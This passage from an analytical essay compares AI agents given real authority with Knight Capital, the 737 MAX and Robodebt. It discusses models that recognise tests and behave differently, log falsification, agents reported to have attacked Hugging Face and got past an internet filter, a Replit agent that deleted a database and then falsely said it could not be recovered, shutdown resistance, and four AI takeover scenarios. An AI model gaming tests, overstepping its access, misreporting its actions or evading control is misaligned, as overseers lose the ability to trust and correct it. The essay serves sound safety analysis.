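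Older systems earned authority only partly through a good record. In the safest fields, engineers could also read the system's design, and they had a backup in case they misread it. An agency can build a backup for an AI agent, but it cannot read the agent's design in the same way. It therefore has to rely more on the record, which was the weaker part of the evidence for aircraft.

### When the supplier replaces the model

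A record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. Once Knight had moved the counter used to stop Power Peg, the function's earlier record was no evidence of how it would behave, though its name and most of its code were the same.

Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure to be confident that the repair did no harm. Retraining a language model changes many weights at once, so the agency has even less reason to assume that the parts it was happy with are unaffected.

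A supplier might answer that its previous five models were all reliable, so the sixth probably will be too. Littlewood and Strigini considered the same argument about companies with a good method of writing software. Starting from no opinion, an observer who has seen *n* successes in *n* attempts should give the next one a probability of

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If five models have all been good, the estimated probability that the sixth will be good too is 6/7, which leaves about a 14 per cent chance that it will fall short. They thought even 6/7 was probably optimistic, because the new product might differ from the old ones in some important way.

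Successive AI models can differ a great deal. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and its successor, Astra, never did. If the result is sound, Sol's record would have made people far too pessimistic about Astra. A model's good record could likewise make people far too optimistic about its successor.

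The stages of a single model's training can matter as much. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tracked how often an open model mentioned that it might be taking a test. It reports that one stage of training sharply reduced these remarks and that the next, which rewarded the model for correct answers, strongly increased them again.

An agency could avoid change by insisting on keeping the version it tested, since a model whose weights stay fixed does not learn from the claims it decides. But the agency would then miss improvements, including fixes for weaknesses that attackers had learned to exploit, and it would need a supplier willing to keep an old model running.

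### When the tasks widen

Giving an AI agent more authority usually means giving it different work. An agency pleased with how its agent handles unemployment claims may add disability claims, where the evidence is a doctor's letter rather than a payslip. The agent's weights are the same, but the agency can infer little about its error rate on disability claims from its record on unemployment claims.

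Littlewood and Strigini thought it was a mistake to describe a program's reliability without specifying its environment. The same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others, and engineers could not calculate its reliability at one site from tests at another, or say what made one environment harder than the next. Bridge builders know that a heavier lorry puts more stress on a bridge, but nobody has a similar rule for predicting whether a language model will make more mistakes on a doctor's letter than on a payslip.

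In the older cases, Boeing also made this mistake when it extended MCAS to lower speeds, as did Australian officials when they made income averaging the default.

The manager's proposal would widen the agent's work even if the kind of claim stayed the same. During the trial, an officer read every recommendation. The agent could not pay claimants, so they had no reason to study which wording led the agent to recommend approval. Once it can pay them, some will look for wording that gets a claim approved, and the letters will gradually stop resembling the 3,000 in the trial.

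### When the model recognises a test

A program can also behave well because somebody is testing it. In 2015 US regulators accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software detected an emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. Engineers had written that behaviour on purpose, but researchers worry that language models could develop similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

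Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied it with OpenAI during part of the training of OpenAI's model o3. This stage came before any safety training and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, to improve the model's abilities. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero.

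A rise to 20.6 per cent would hardly matter if the model recognised only those tests and the rest were a fair sample. An agency that discarded 20.6 per cent of its 3,000 trials would still have 2,382, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise only from 0.1 to about 0.13 per cent. But if the model recognised 90 per cent of the tests, the other 300 could not support a bound lower than 1 per cent, and if it recognised them all, a clean record would be no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

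Nobody can be sure which trials to throw out, because the 20.6 per cent includes only the cases in which the model wrote down its suspicion. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, Hobbhahn (2025) asked how far anyone could trust the other 80 per cent. There is some evidence that models can detect a test without writing that down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple statistical classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models.

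Several measurements from 2026 give a mixed picture of how common this is. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real conversations or coding sessions, and asked questions such as whether the exchange served a real need. A model's score is how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

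This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, but the model may not consider the possibility unprompted. When researchers count unprompted remarks about being tested, they sometimes find very few. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in under 5 per cent of cases in every condition. The result also depends on the test. Researchers have carefully built tests that some models could barely tell from real use.

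The figures also do not rise steadily from one model to the next. Forkast, a trade news site, reported that Apollo found such remarks in 16 per cent of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported that Astra then made many more of them than Sol, and that Apollo thought this made its tests of Astra much less informative.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

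Apollo and OpenAI edited a model's written reasoning to see whether its good behaviour depended on recognising a test. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages about being in a test and decreased when they inserted such passages. The effect was clear but partial, so recognising a test explained only some of the good behaviour. Anthropic intervened more directly on Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal patterns linked to recognising a test. TheZvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company as finding "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly complying with harmful instructions.

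Anthropic also gave a more innocent explanation for that result. Wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model notices that something is wrong with the request. A bank clerk who asks herself whether a strange transfer is a training exercise is also more likely to spot a real fraud. If the model works the same way, suppressing the thought would make it worse at noticing misuse, and its good behaviour in tests might still carry over to real use.

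Other researchers have found hardly any effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that a safety claim based on tests can mislead unless it specifies which kind of awareness the researchers measured. That seems right, since noticing a test, mentioning it and acting on it are easy to confuse, and a model may do one without the others.

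Training a model to behave better can make the question harder to answer. In one test OpenAI described, the model had to decide whether to falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between the late stage of ability training and the finished o3, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent of samples, and reasoning about who might be checking or grading the model fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The model may have learned to be honest or learned not to mention the checking. OpenAI's researchers were still working on how to tell which.

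The same doubt applies to Astra's perfect score on the test built after the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, argues that Astra could pass many of OpenAI's published tests without being better aligned than Sol. This doesn't show that Astra is worse, and OpenAI says that evaluation awareness limits its results. But Sol's 48 per cent is stronger evidence than Astra's zero, because a model has no obvious reason to misbehave more when it thinks someone is testing it, unless it decides that nothing in the test is real.

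### Older systems that learned

Some older automated systems did adapt, though people who contrast them with AI often say they didn't. Knight's router, MCAS and Robodebt's averaging rule were not among them, and changed only when somebody changed them.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit applications its officials should check. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), describes the model as self-learning. It gave each new application a risk score based on examples of correct and incorrect earlier applications. An official then reviewed those with the highest scores without being told why the model had picked them. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The model was one part of a larger scandal in which the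 authorities wrongly treated many thousands of parents as fraudsters.

"Self-learning" might mean that a model updates itself after each case or that staff retrain it from time to time. The difference matters little to anyone relying on the model's record, because in both cases the record comes from an earlier version. The record was also doubtful, because if officials wrongly judged a family's application to be incorrect, their mistake would count as a success for the model that had flagged it. The same mistake could then be used to train the next version.

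Economists have studied a different kind of adaptation in programs that set prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market in which a learning program set each firm's prices. The program estimated the long-run profit from each price, given the prices all the firms had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and then revised its estimates.

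The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they still settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the second cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This response resembles how a human cartel punishes a member who cheats, and it made undercutting unprofitable.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji found something similar in simulated financial markets. Their trading programs learned to hold back from competing and so earned more than competition would have allowed. In some conditions, the programs did this through a threat of punishment like the one in the pricing study. In others, without any threat, each program tried trading aggressively, got poor results by chance, and gave up on the strategy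 too soon. Because the programs all learned in the same faulty way, they all traded cautiously and all profited.

These simulations show that collusion can come from learning alone, but not how often it happens in real markets. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on a strategy, in a market where customers and costs hardly changed. A real shop would face new rivals and new products long before then, though its owner could train the program in a simulation first. The programs were also much simpler than a language model, and competitors in a real market may not all use the same method.

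The simulations do show a weakness in clean records. Each pricing program, examined by itself, found a profitable price and violated no instructions. A firm that tested its program against a rival with a fixed price would have missed the collusion, which depends on the other program learning too.

The better contrast with AI agents is how much a system can do with what it has learned. The Dutch model could produce only a score and the pricing programs only a price, so people at least knew where to look for a change. A change in an AI agent's behavior might appear in a letter, a payment or a request to another agent.

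### What cheap testing catches

A defender of the agent could reply that it is much easier to test than an aircraft. If the agent takes a minute to decide a claim, an agency running 1,000 copies could test it on 300,000 invented claims in five hours, and if all the answers were right, the bound would be 0.001 per cent. The agency could repeat the whole test overnight when the supplier replaces the model, whereas an airline could not refly 28 million hours after every change to the code.

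The 1993 calculations partly support this reply. Butler and Finelli had in mind flight computers, which handle ten or more inputs a second and which engineers could not usually test much faster than real time. They also calculated that if a system received one input a day and a tester could check each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time would fall from 1.14 million years to about 16 months. They set such systems aside because few real-time systems are like that. But a benefits office is fairly close, since it can take days over a claim, and it rarely needs a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

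AI companies already test on this scale. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its behaviour on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks and found about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as Sol received. Such tests are very good at finding common mistakes and at showing whether a new model has reintroduced an old one. They can also help when a model takes on a wider range of tasks, if someone first writes realistic examples of the new work.

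Testers find the common faults early, but rare ones take much longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. By the 130th failure, they had spent nearly 12 times as long on testing as by the 40th, but the expected time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

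Somebody also has to decide whether 300,000 answers are right. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They agreed that fast, cheap computers had made very extensive testing possible, but thought the main doubt had moved to the test itself, including whether the judge of the answers can be trusted. An agency could hardly pay officers to read all those files, so it would probably use another AI model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, raises this concern about Anthropic's testing, where the evaluators are largely from the same model family as the model being tested. If both models misread students' payslips in the same way, the judge will mark wrong answers as right, no matter how many cases the agency tests.

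Invented claims also contain only the difficulties their writers thought of. OpenAI's test of agents going beyond their target, for example, is now useful mainly for checking that a later model does not repeat the Hugging Face attack. A model that recognises an invented claim may also treat it differently from a real one, in which case running more invented claims adds nothing.

The agency can get around some of these problems by checking real decisions. Suppose the agent decides 150,000 claims a year, and officers pick 3,000 of them at random after the decision and work through each file again without seeing the agent's answer. Because the claims are real, the agent has no staged test to recognise. The sample also reflects the current model and the current mix of claimants. If the officers found no errors, that would support an error rate below 0.1 per cent for that year's decisions. The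 check would take about as much of the officers' time as the original trial, and the agency would have to repeat it every year. Even then, a serious mistake affecting 20 of the 150,000 claimants would have only about a one in three chance of turning up in the sample.

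## Could the older systems be stopped and their harm undone, and could AI?

Checking an AI agent's decisions protects people only if somebody can act on the results. In the three older cases, somebody eventually stopped the system causing the harm. Knight took about 45 minutes to do so, the US aviation regulator four and a half months, and the Australian government more than four years.

### From the first harm to the stop

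Knight had a warning before it lost any money. On the day of the failure, one of its internal systems sent staff 97 emails about an error in the router between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Soon after trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The account also collected shares from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position had come from.

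Knight could have disconnected the router at any moment. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff had no clear guidance on when to do so, and they tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers still had the old Power Peg code, so they began sending unwanted orders too.

The 737 MAX took longer to stop, although officials suspected the cause early. The FAA (2020), the US regulator that had certified the aircraft, reports that evidence of a possible contributor to the Lion Air crash had emerged by 5 November 2018, a week after the accident. Two days later the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser began to move by itself. It called this an interim measure and told Boeing to work on the software, but the aircraft kept flying.

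According to an FAA risk report described by Good Morning America, the fleet could have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years if nobody changed MCAS. That averages one crash every three years, which may have made a few more months of flying look tolerable. The second crash came 125 days after 5 November. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, when satellite data and wreckage suggested that the two accidents had a common cause. China's regulator had grounded it two days earlier.

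Robodebt lasted longest. The lawyers and tribunal members who objected to the method could not stop it, but ministers could have at any time. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. Days later it conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had charged to Deanna Amato was unlawful.

Stopping each system was technically easy. Knight had to disconnect some servers, regulators had to keep aircraft on the ground, and the department had to stop sending letters. Most of the delay occurred because people did not know enough, or knew but were unwilling to accept the consequences of stopping.

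### What could be repaired

Finextra's *Knight Capital blames tech glitch for stock market chaos* reported that Knight removed the faulty software and had sold the unwanted shares by the next day. Knight could not reverse most of the trades, however. According to NPR, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, and only those made at prices at least 30 per cent away from the opening price. Everyone else who had traded with Knight's router kept their gains or losses.

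Knight Capital Group survived because other firms put in money. On 6 August 2012, it announced that investors had provided $400 million in return for preferred stock convertible into about 73 per cent of the company (Knight Capital Group 2012). The exchange's rules normally required shareholders to approve such a deal, but Knight's audit committee decided that waiting for a vote would endanger the firm, and the exchange let the deal go ahead before the market opened that Monday. The investors Knight named included GETCO, a trading firm that combined with Knight the following July.

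The 737 MAX got the most thorough repair. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that the US grounding lasted from 13 March 2019 to 18 November 2020, just over 20 months. More than 40 FAA staff worked on the review full time. The new MCAS compares both sensors, acts only once each time they detect a steep angle, and always leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose. The review also found a very unlikely computer failure that had played no part in either crash but would have required a quick response from the crew. Boeing added a monitor to shut down the false commands this failure could produce.

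The FAA relied on crews to carry out a procedure after the first crash, but after the second it required that the aircraft remain safe even if crews were slow to do so. Boeing also reversed its position on training, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing's chief technical pilot had complained in June 2017 that Lion Air might need a simulator to fly the MAX, and said he was scrambling to undo this.

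The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial. The government had charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but in May 2025 it agreed to drop the charge under a deal in which Boeing would pay and invest more than $1.1 billion, including a further $445 million for the victims' families (Fortune, 2025). The judge allowed the dismissal but thought the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, according to The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026). Some families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit (2026) rejected their challenge on 31 March 2026.

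Australia was slower to repair the financial harm. In 2020 the government began to refund the roughly A$751 million it had collected and dropped its claim to the remaining A$1 billion or so. In 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of a further A$112 million. People who had sued then reopened the case, using evidence the royal commission had uncovered. In September 2025, ten years after the first debts, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

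These corrections could not help the 346 people who died in the two MAX crashes, and a refund in 2020 did not give a family the rent money it had lacked in 2017. When people say that society corrected these systems, they mostly mean that it protected later passengers and claimants. That protection is valuable, but it is possible only if the institutions that make the corrections survive the failure.

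### When an institution cannot do without the system

Dependence on a system is the most familiar obstacle to stopping it, but in the older cases that dependence was mild. Airlines could fly other aircraft while the MAX was grounded, and Knight's customers could use other brokers. Robodebt's expected savings gave ministers a reason to continue it, but claimants did not need the scheme to receive their payments.

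The imagined benefits agency could be in a worse position. Suppose its AI agent decides 150,000 claims a year, and an officer can decide 1,500. The agency once employed 100 officers and now has ten. If the officers discovered that the agent decided 1 per cent of claims wrongly, it would be making 1,500 mistakes a year. But if the agency turned it off, the ten officers could decide only 15,000 claims a year, and the other 135,000 claimants would have to wait. A humane and careful manager might well leave the faulty agent running, because stopping it would hurt far more people.

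Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, give a mathematical account of this kind of choice. In their model, a person is more reliable than an AI agent but costs more, and each change of control has a price. Errors come in clusters, because an agent that has made a mistake may build on it. If each error leads on average to *n* more, and *n* is below 1, a single error grows to

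1 / (1 − *n*)

errors in total. That is two errors when *n* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. A supervisor who lowers *n* by checking the agent's work therefore prevents many errors besides the ones they catch.

There is some evidence that errors cluster. In recorded sessions of coding agents, the researchers predicted errors better when they took earlier errors into account. They call this analysis exploratory, and the sessions they used to test it contained only 52 incidents. Their model also assumes that the supervisor notices errors promptly, which Knight's staff did not. It further assumes that a person is always available to take over, but an agency that has let its officers go cannot hand the work back to people immediately.

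A recoverable loss can look permanent if people rely on the agent to tell them whether it can be undone. Yan and colleagues describe a coding agent run by the company Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting changes. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could recover the data.

### When there are many copies

The 737 MAX had already spread around the world when the FAA grounded it, so dozens of countries had to act. But each aircraft was large and had a registration number and a known owner, and nobody could duplicate it by copying a file, as people can with an AI model.

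A language model that runs only on its developer's servers is in some ways easier to stop than an aircraft, because the developer can refuse all requests at once. But if the developer publishes the weights or somebody steals them, anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model, and turning off the original servers does not stop the copies.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. Major providers already have the basic technology for 15 of them in commercial use. Ansari concluded that these 15 are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and its users are not too capable. None of the 20 was adequate against a capable state that ran a model itself. People who retrain a model can remove the restrictions built into it, although controls outside the model may survive.

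Spread and dependence can make each other worse. If 50 agencies use copies of one model and a serious fault appears in it, all 50 need officers, or another supplier, in the same week. An agency that had planned to borrow staff from its neighbours would find them short of staff too.

### When the system works against being stopped

We can learn almost nothing from the older cases about a system that resists being stopped. MCAS came closest because it repeatedly countered the pilots, but a crew could stop it by cutting power to the motor. Knight's router kept trading because nobody disconnected it. Officials, rather than the system itself, defended Robodebt against its critics.

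An AI agent could resist being switched off without any wish to survive. Being switched off would prevent it from finishing its task, so a goal-directed agent that can predict the shutdown and has some means of preventing it may treat it like any other obstacle. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents treated the rules of their test in much the same way, although their aim was to pass the test, and OpenAI was able to contain them.

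People should plan differently for resistance than for dependence and spread. An institution can measure and reduce dependence and spread without the system hindering it, but a system that resists being stopped could make the measurements themselves unreliable. For example, an agent might accept every shutdown drill because it accepts being shut down, or because it has recognised that they are drills.

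### The first critical try

People who fear advanced AI often say that humanity must get alignment right on the first critical try. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend, and the first critical try is the first time a failure of alignment could not be survived or corrected. Engineers and regulators were still there to investigate after the Lion Air crash and after the second crash, but nobody would be able to do so after a failure on the first critical try.

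The phrase can make the danger sound greater than the logic alone supports, because any unrecoverable disaster, however unlikely, has to be avoided the first time and every time after that. People also sometimes succeed at a very hard task on the first attempt, as Apollo 11 did when it landed on the Moon in July 1969. But another crew had rehearsed two months earlier, flying the landing craft down to about 15 kilometres above the surface and coming back. The hard question for AI is whether safe rehearsals can be enough like the real thing.

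In four situations, AI systems could take control from people and keep it. These situations differ in how many systems would have to act, whether they would need to work together, and how much time people would have to respond.

| Situation | How wide delegation bears on it | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| One AI could take over alone | An AI that already controls money, computers or weapons needs less ability to gain the rest | Keep every single system weak compared with the rest of the world |
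| Several AIs could take over by coordinating | People need AI to guard against AI, so more power passes through such systems | Stop the systems from communicating unobserved, and use some guards that are not AI agents |
| Many AIs could take over by acting separately within a short period | Many institutions use the same few models, so one event can set off failures everywhere | Use different models, and keep enough people to handle several failures at once |
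| Many AIs could take over by acting separately over a long period | Institutions that depend on AI are slow to remove a system that fails | Find and correct each failure before the next |

Of the four, the first may be the easiest to avoid, if no company or government lets one system get far ahead of everything else. The second is harder to avoid, because a bank that fears attacks by very capable AI will probably want an AI to defend it, and so will other banks. Eventually, these defending AIs together could overpower the people they protect. Keeping the AIs apart would help, but OpenAI's test agents showed how hard that can be.

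The third situation requires no messages. Suppose a disaster would require ten agents to misbehave in the same week, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any given week. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten misbehave is 0.01 to the tenth power, or one in 100 billion billion. Now suppose all ten run on the same model, and each week there is a one in a thousand chance of an event, such as a war or a cyberattack, that would make them all misbehave. The probability of disaster is then about one in a thousand. Nearly all of the danger comes from what the agents have in common, so an institution cannot judge it by testing its own agent.

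The Flash Crash was a small example of programs causing harm together without planning to. None of them was seeking power, so the comparison with AI shows only that separate systems can fail within minutes of each other.

In the fourth situation, people have more time. If one agent misuses its access in March and an unrelated one does so in September, people can remove the first and recover before dealing with the second. This helps only if they can remove the first faulty agent. An agency with only ten officers left might still be running it in September.

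### Does gradual progress give more than one chance?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do not think rehearsals will be good enough. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they expect researchers to learn many things from weak AI systems. But they argue that an AI weak enough to study safely must differ in many critical ways from the first one powerful enough to be a point of no return. Even a mature science would struggle to deal with all those differences in advance, they say, and the science of AI is far from mature. They add that this argument does not depend on how fast AI improves.

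The book gives a small example of safety training that failed to carry over from one language to another. In late 2022, companies trained their models, in English, to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get around such refusals by asking in Portuguese. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that a much more capable system will also learn to think in ways that its safeguards do not cover.

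In *More Was Possible*, a review published in September 2025, Collier gave the gradualist reply to the claim that humanity gets only one chance. Collier thought the claim assumed, without saying so, that present systems differ so much from a future superintelligence that studying them can teach us nothing about it. If progress is continuous, even if fairly quick, Collier argued, each generation will resemble the last, people can work on problems as they appear, and there will be "more than one shot at the goal".

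A long rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, which Clara Collier answered in the comments, distinguished having useful earlier experience from having more than one attempt, two ideas that the review had joined. In its example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Engineers would know a lot from earlier spaceflight, all of it relevant, but they would still have only one attempt. Similarly, catching a weak AI that tries and fails to seize power would give researchers useful information but no experience of an AI that could succeed. The first AI able to take over might also be the first to plan seriously for it, since the plan would have been useless to a weaker one.

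In her answer, Collier called the number of attempts the crux. She claimed only that gradual progress might make people safe, and said the book had promised to show that it could not. She also objected to the idea of a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. In her view, an AI might outperform human experts and still fail to take over, for instance because making a biological weapon requires many slow experiments. What happens at that stage would depend on how people respond.

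The rebuttal seems right that ten failures by systems that could not take over do not count as ten "shots" at controlling one that could. Collier seems right that this leaves the outcome open, because the value of the earlier failures depends on how much of what people learn from them applies to the later system. The methamphetamine example supports both sides a little. The English training did not cover Portuguese, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect, but somebody noticed, and the developers could keep training the model.

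The test for analogies also applies between weak and strong AIs. A lesson carries over if the cause of the failure is present in both and the stronger AI's added capability does not stop the repair from working. If a model cheats because its training rewarded cheating, developers can correct the rewards, and there is some reason to expect the correction to help with its successors. But a model that behaves well because it cannot get away with misbehaving may stop behaving well once it can. Researchers cannot always tell these two cases apart.

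Collier's point about power implies that how strong an AI must be to escape correction depends partly on what people have already handed to it. Neither side developed this. A system of moderate ability might be no great danger while people run the power stations and can do without it for a month, but it could be much harder to correct if it and its copies already ran them. Institutions that delegate widely may therefore bring the first critical try closer even if nobody builds a more intelligent AI.

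### What the pauses of 2026 show

Developers did stop some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Although the agents were on OpenAI's own computers, it took nine days from the first harm to work out whose system had caused it, longer than the FAA took to issue its first warning about MCAS.

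OpenAI then paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, paused its riskier training for several weeks.

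*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported another incident, on 20 September, in which an agent in training got past a filter on its internet access and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models, covering training, testing and use with software tools. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

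At the end of the month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority.

These decisions are good evidence that AI companies can still stop. OpenAI halted expensive work several times in about two months, despite strong commercial reasons to carry on. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a model prevented a pause. The second pause shows that the first had not solved the problem, much as Knight's repair of one trading desk in 2011 did not protect its router in 2012.

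But the developer was stopping its own projects. GPT-6.1 Astra had no customers, so shelving it was more like delaying a new aircraft than grounding one that airlines were already flying. The wider September pause may have affected some systems in use, since it covered work with software tools, but press reports treated it mainly as a pause in training. None of the pauses tested whether a hospital or a benefits agency could manage without a model it used every day. They also could not affect copies of other developers' models that anyone can download.

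The pauses were voluntary too, and the companies could choose not to pause next time. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped an earlier pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The FAA, by contrast, did not need Boeing's consent to ground the MAX.

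A public body that relies on an AI agent could test whether it can do without the agent by turning it off for a week, with an hour's warning, and counting how many claims its officers decide. It can't learn much about this from a developer's decision to delay a new model.

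## Do the famous failures make AI look worse than it is?

Knight's router, MCAS and Robodebt became well known because they did harm. Order routers that send the right orders and benefit calculators that pay people correctly do not prompt regulatory investigations or royal commissions. Anyone who collects cases of delegated authority from inquiries and news reports is therefore selecting on the outcome, since whether a case is included depends on how it turned out.

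A collection of famous cases cannot show how often delegation fails. Suppose institutions have handed decisions to 10,000 automated systems and 1 per cent of them failed badly. If half of the 100 failures became famous, and one in a thousand of the 9,900 successes did, people would have heard of 50 failures and about ten successes. Failures would make up 83 per cent of the famous cases. If 10 per cent of the systems had failed instead, that share would be 98 per cent, so the famous cases would look much the same despite a tenfold rise in the failure rate.

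Looking only at famous failures can also mislead people about causes. Somebody warned Knight, Boeing and the Australian government before the worst of the harm, but these cases alone can't show that ignored warnings lead to disaster. Most large projects probably produce a few worried emails, and hardly anyone searches the files of the successful ones to count them. An inquiry avoids this problem when it traces how one event led to the next. The SEC's account of Power Peg explains Knight's loss equally well regardless of how many other routers worked that day.

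### Precedents chosen to match a fear

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (Miller, 2026) lists thirteen ways in which a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and pairs each with episodes in which a similar pattern has "already caused serious harm". It cites the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires to illustrate the danger that a more capable system will take power from a less capable one. It cites Volkswagen's emissions software and Uber's Greyball program to illustrate the danger that testing will select for deception. Greyball identified probable regulators and showed them cars that did not exist. The essay uses cancer as an example twice, because it seeks resources and deceives the immune system.

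*Precedents for the Unprecedented* starts from each feared harm and then finds historical matches for it, so the number of matches is weak evidence of how likely the harm is. History also includes many small invasions that larger societies defeated, and many firms that passed their tests honestly. In the discussion under the essay, Miller agreed that it "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses".

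The catalogue is better for refuting claims that something could never happen, since one real case is enough. For example, Miller uses the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, to show that people can keep relying on a system they know to be unsafe. The protocol dates from 1989 and has no built-in security. Mistakes and attacks have repeatedly diverted traffic, but nobody can switch the protocol off for long enough to replace it.

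Miller puts air traffic control in the same group, because authorities cannot ground every flight while they replace its ageing software. That may well be true, but a reader who knew the system only from a list of dangers would probably not guess how rarely flights end in fatal accidents. Airlines depend on air traffic control, and they made about 38.7 million flights in 2025 with eight fatal accidents, according to New Mobility News' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026).

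Forecasters usually prefer to start from a rate. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues that stories are good at conveying a risk but bad at predicting, because most are too specific to be probable. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for AI, groups of past events whose frequency might serve as a first estimate, but acknowledged that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The choice of group therefore matters a great deal, since starting from autopilots gives a very different estimate than starting from invading armies.

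### Technologies that turned out to be safe

People who expect AI to be safe select their cases too. In a public debate in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recalled that Socrates had feared writing would ruin people's memories, and that people once thought train passengers could not breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued similarly. The implied argument is that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technology, so they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

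Writing and trains are still in use partly because they proved safe enough to keep. Passenger airships and the pesticides that badly harmed people are missing from the list because the people who thought them dangerous were right. Drawing conclusions from the list is therefore survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that lasted.

A better version of LeCun's argument would be that institutions usually make a dangerous technology safe before it does too much damage. Airliners are good evidence for this, although making them safe took decades and many crashes.

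### How much safer did automation make flying?

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jet airliners into four generations by technology. The rates below are ten-year averages. For the two oldest generations, they come from the last period when airlines still flew those aircraft in large numbers.

| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights |
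|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1952 | Early autopilots, with dials and gauges | 2.45 (around 1980) |
| Second | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 (around 2010) |
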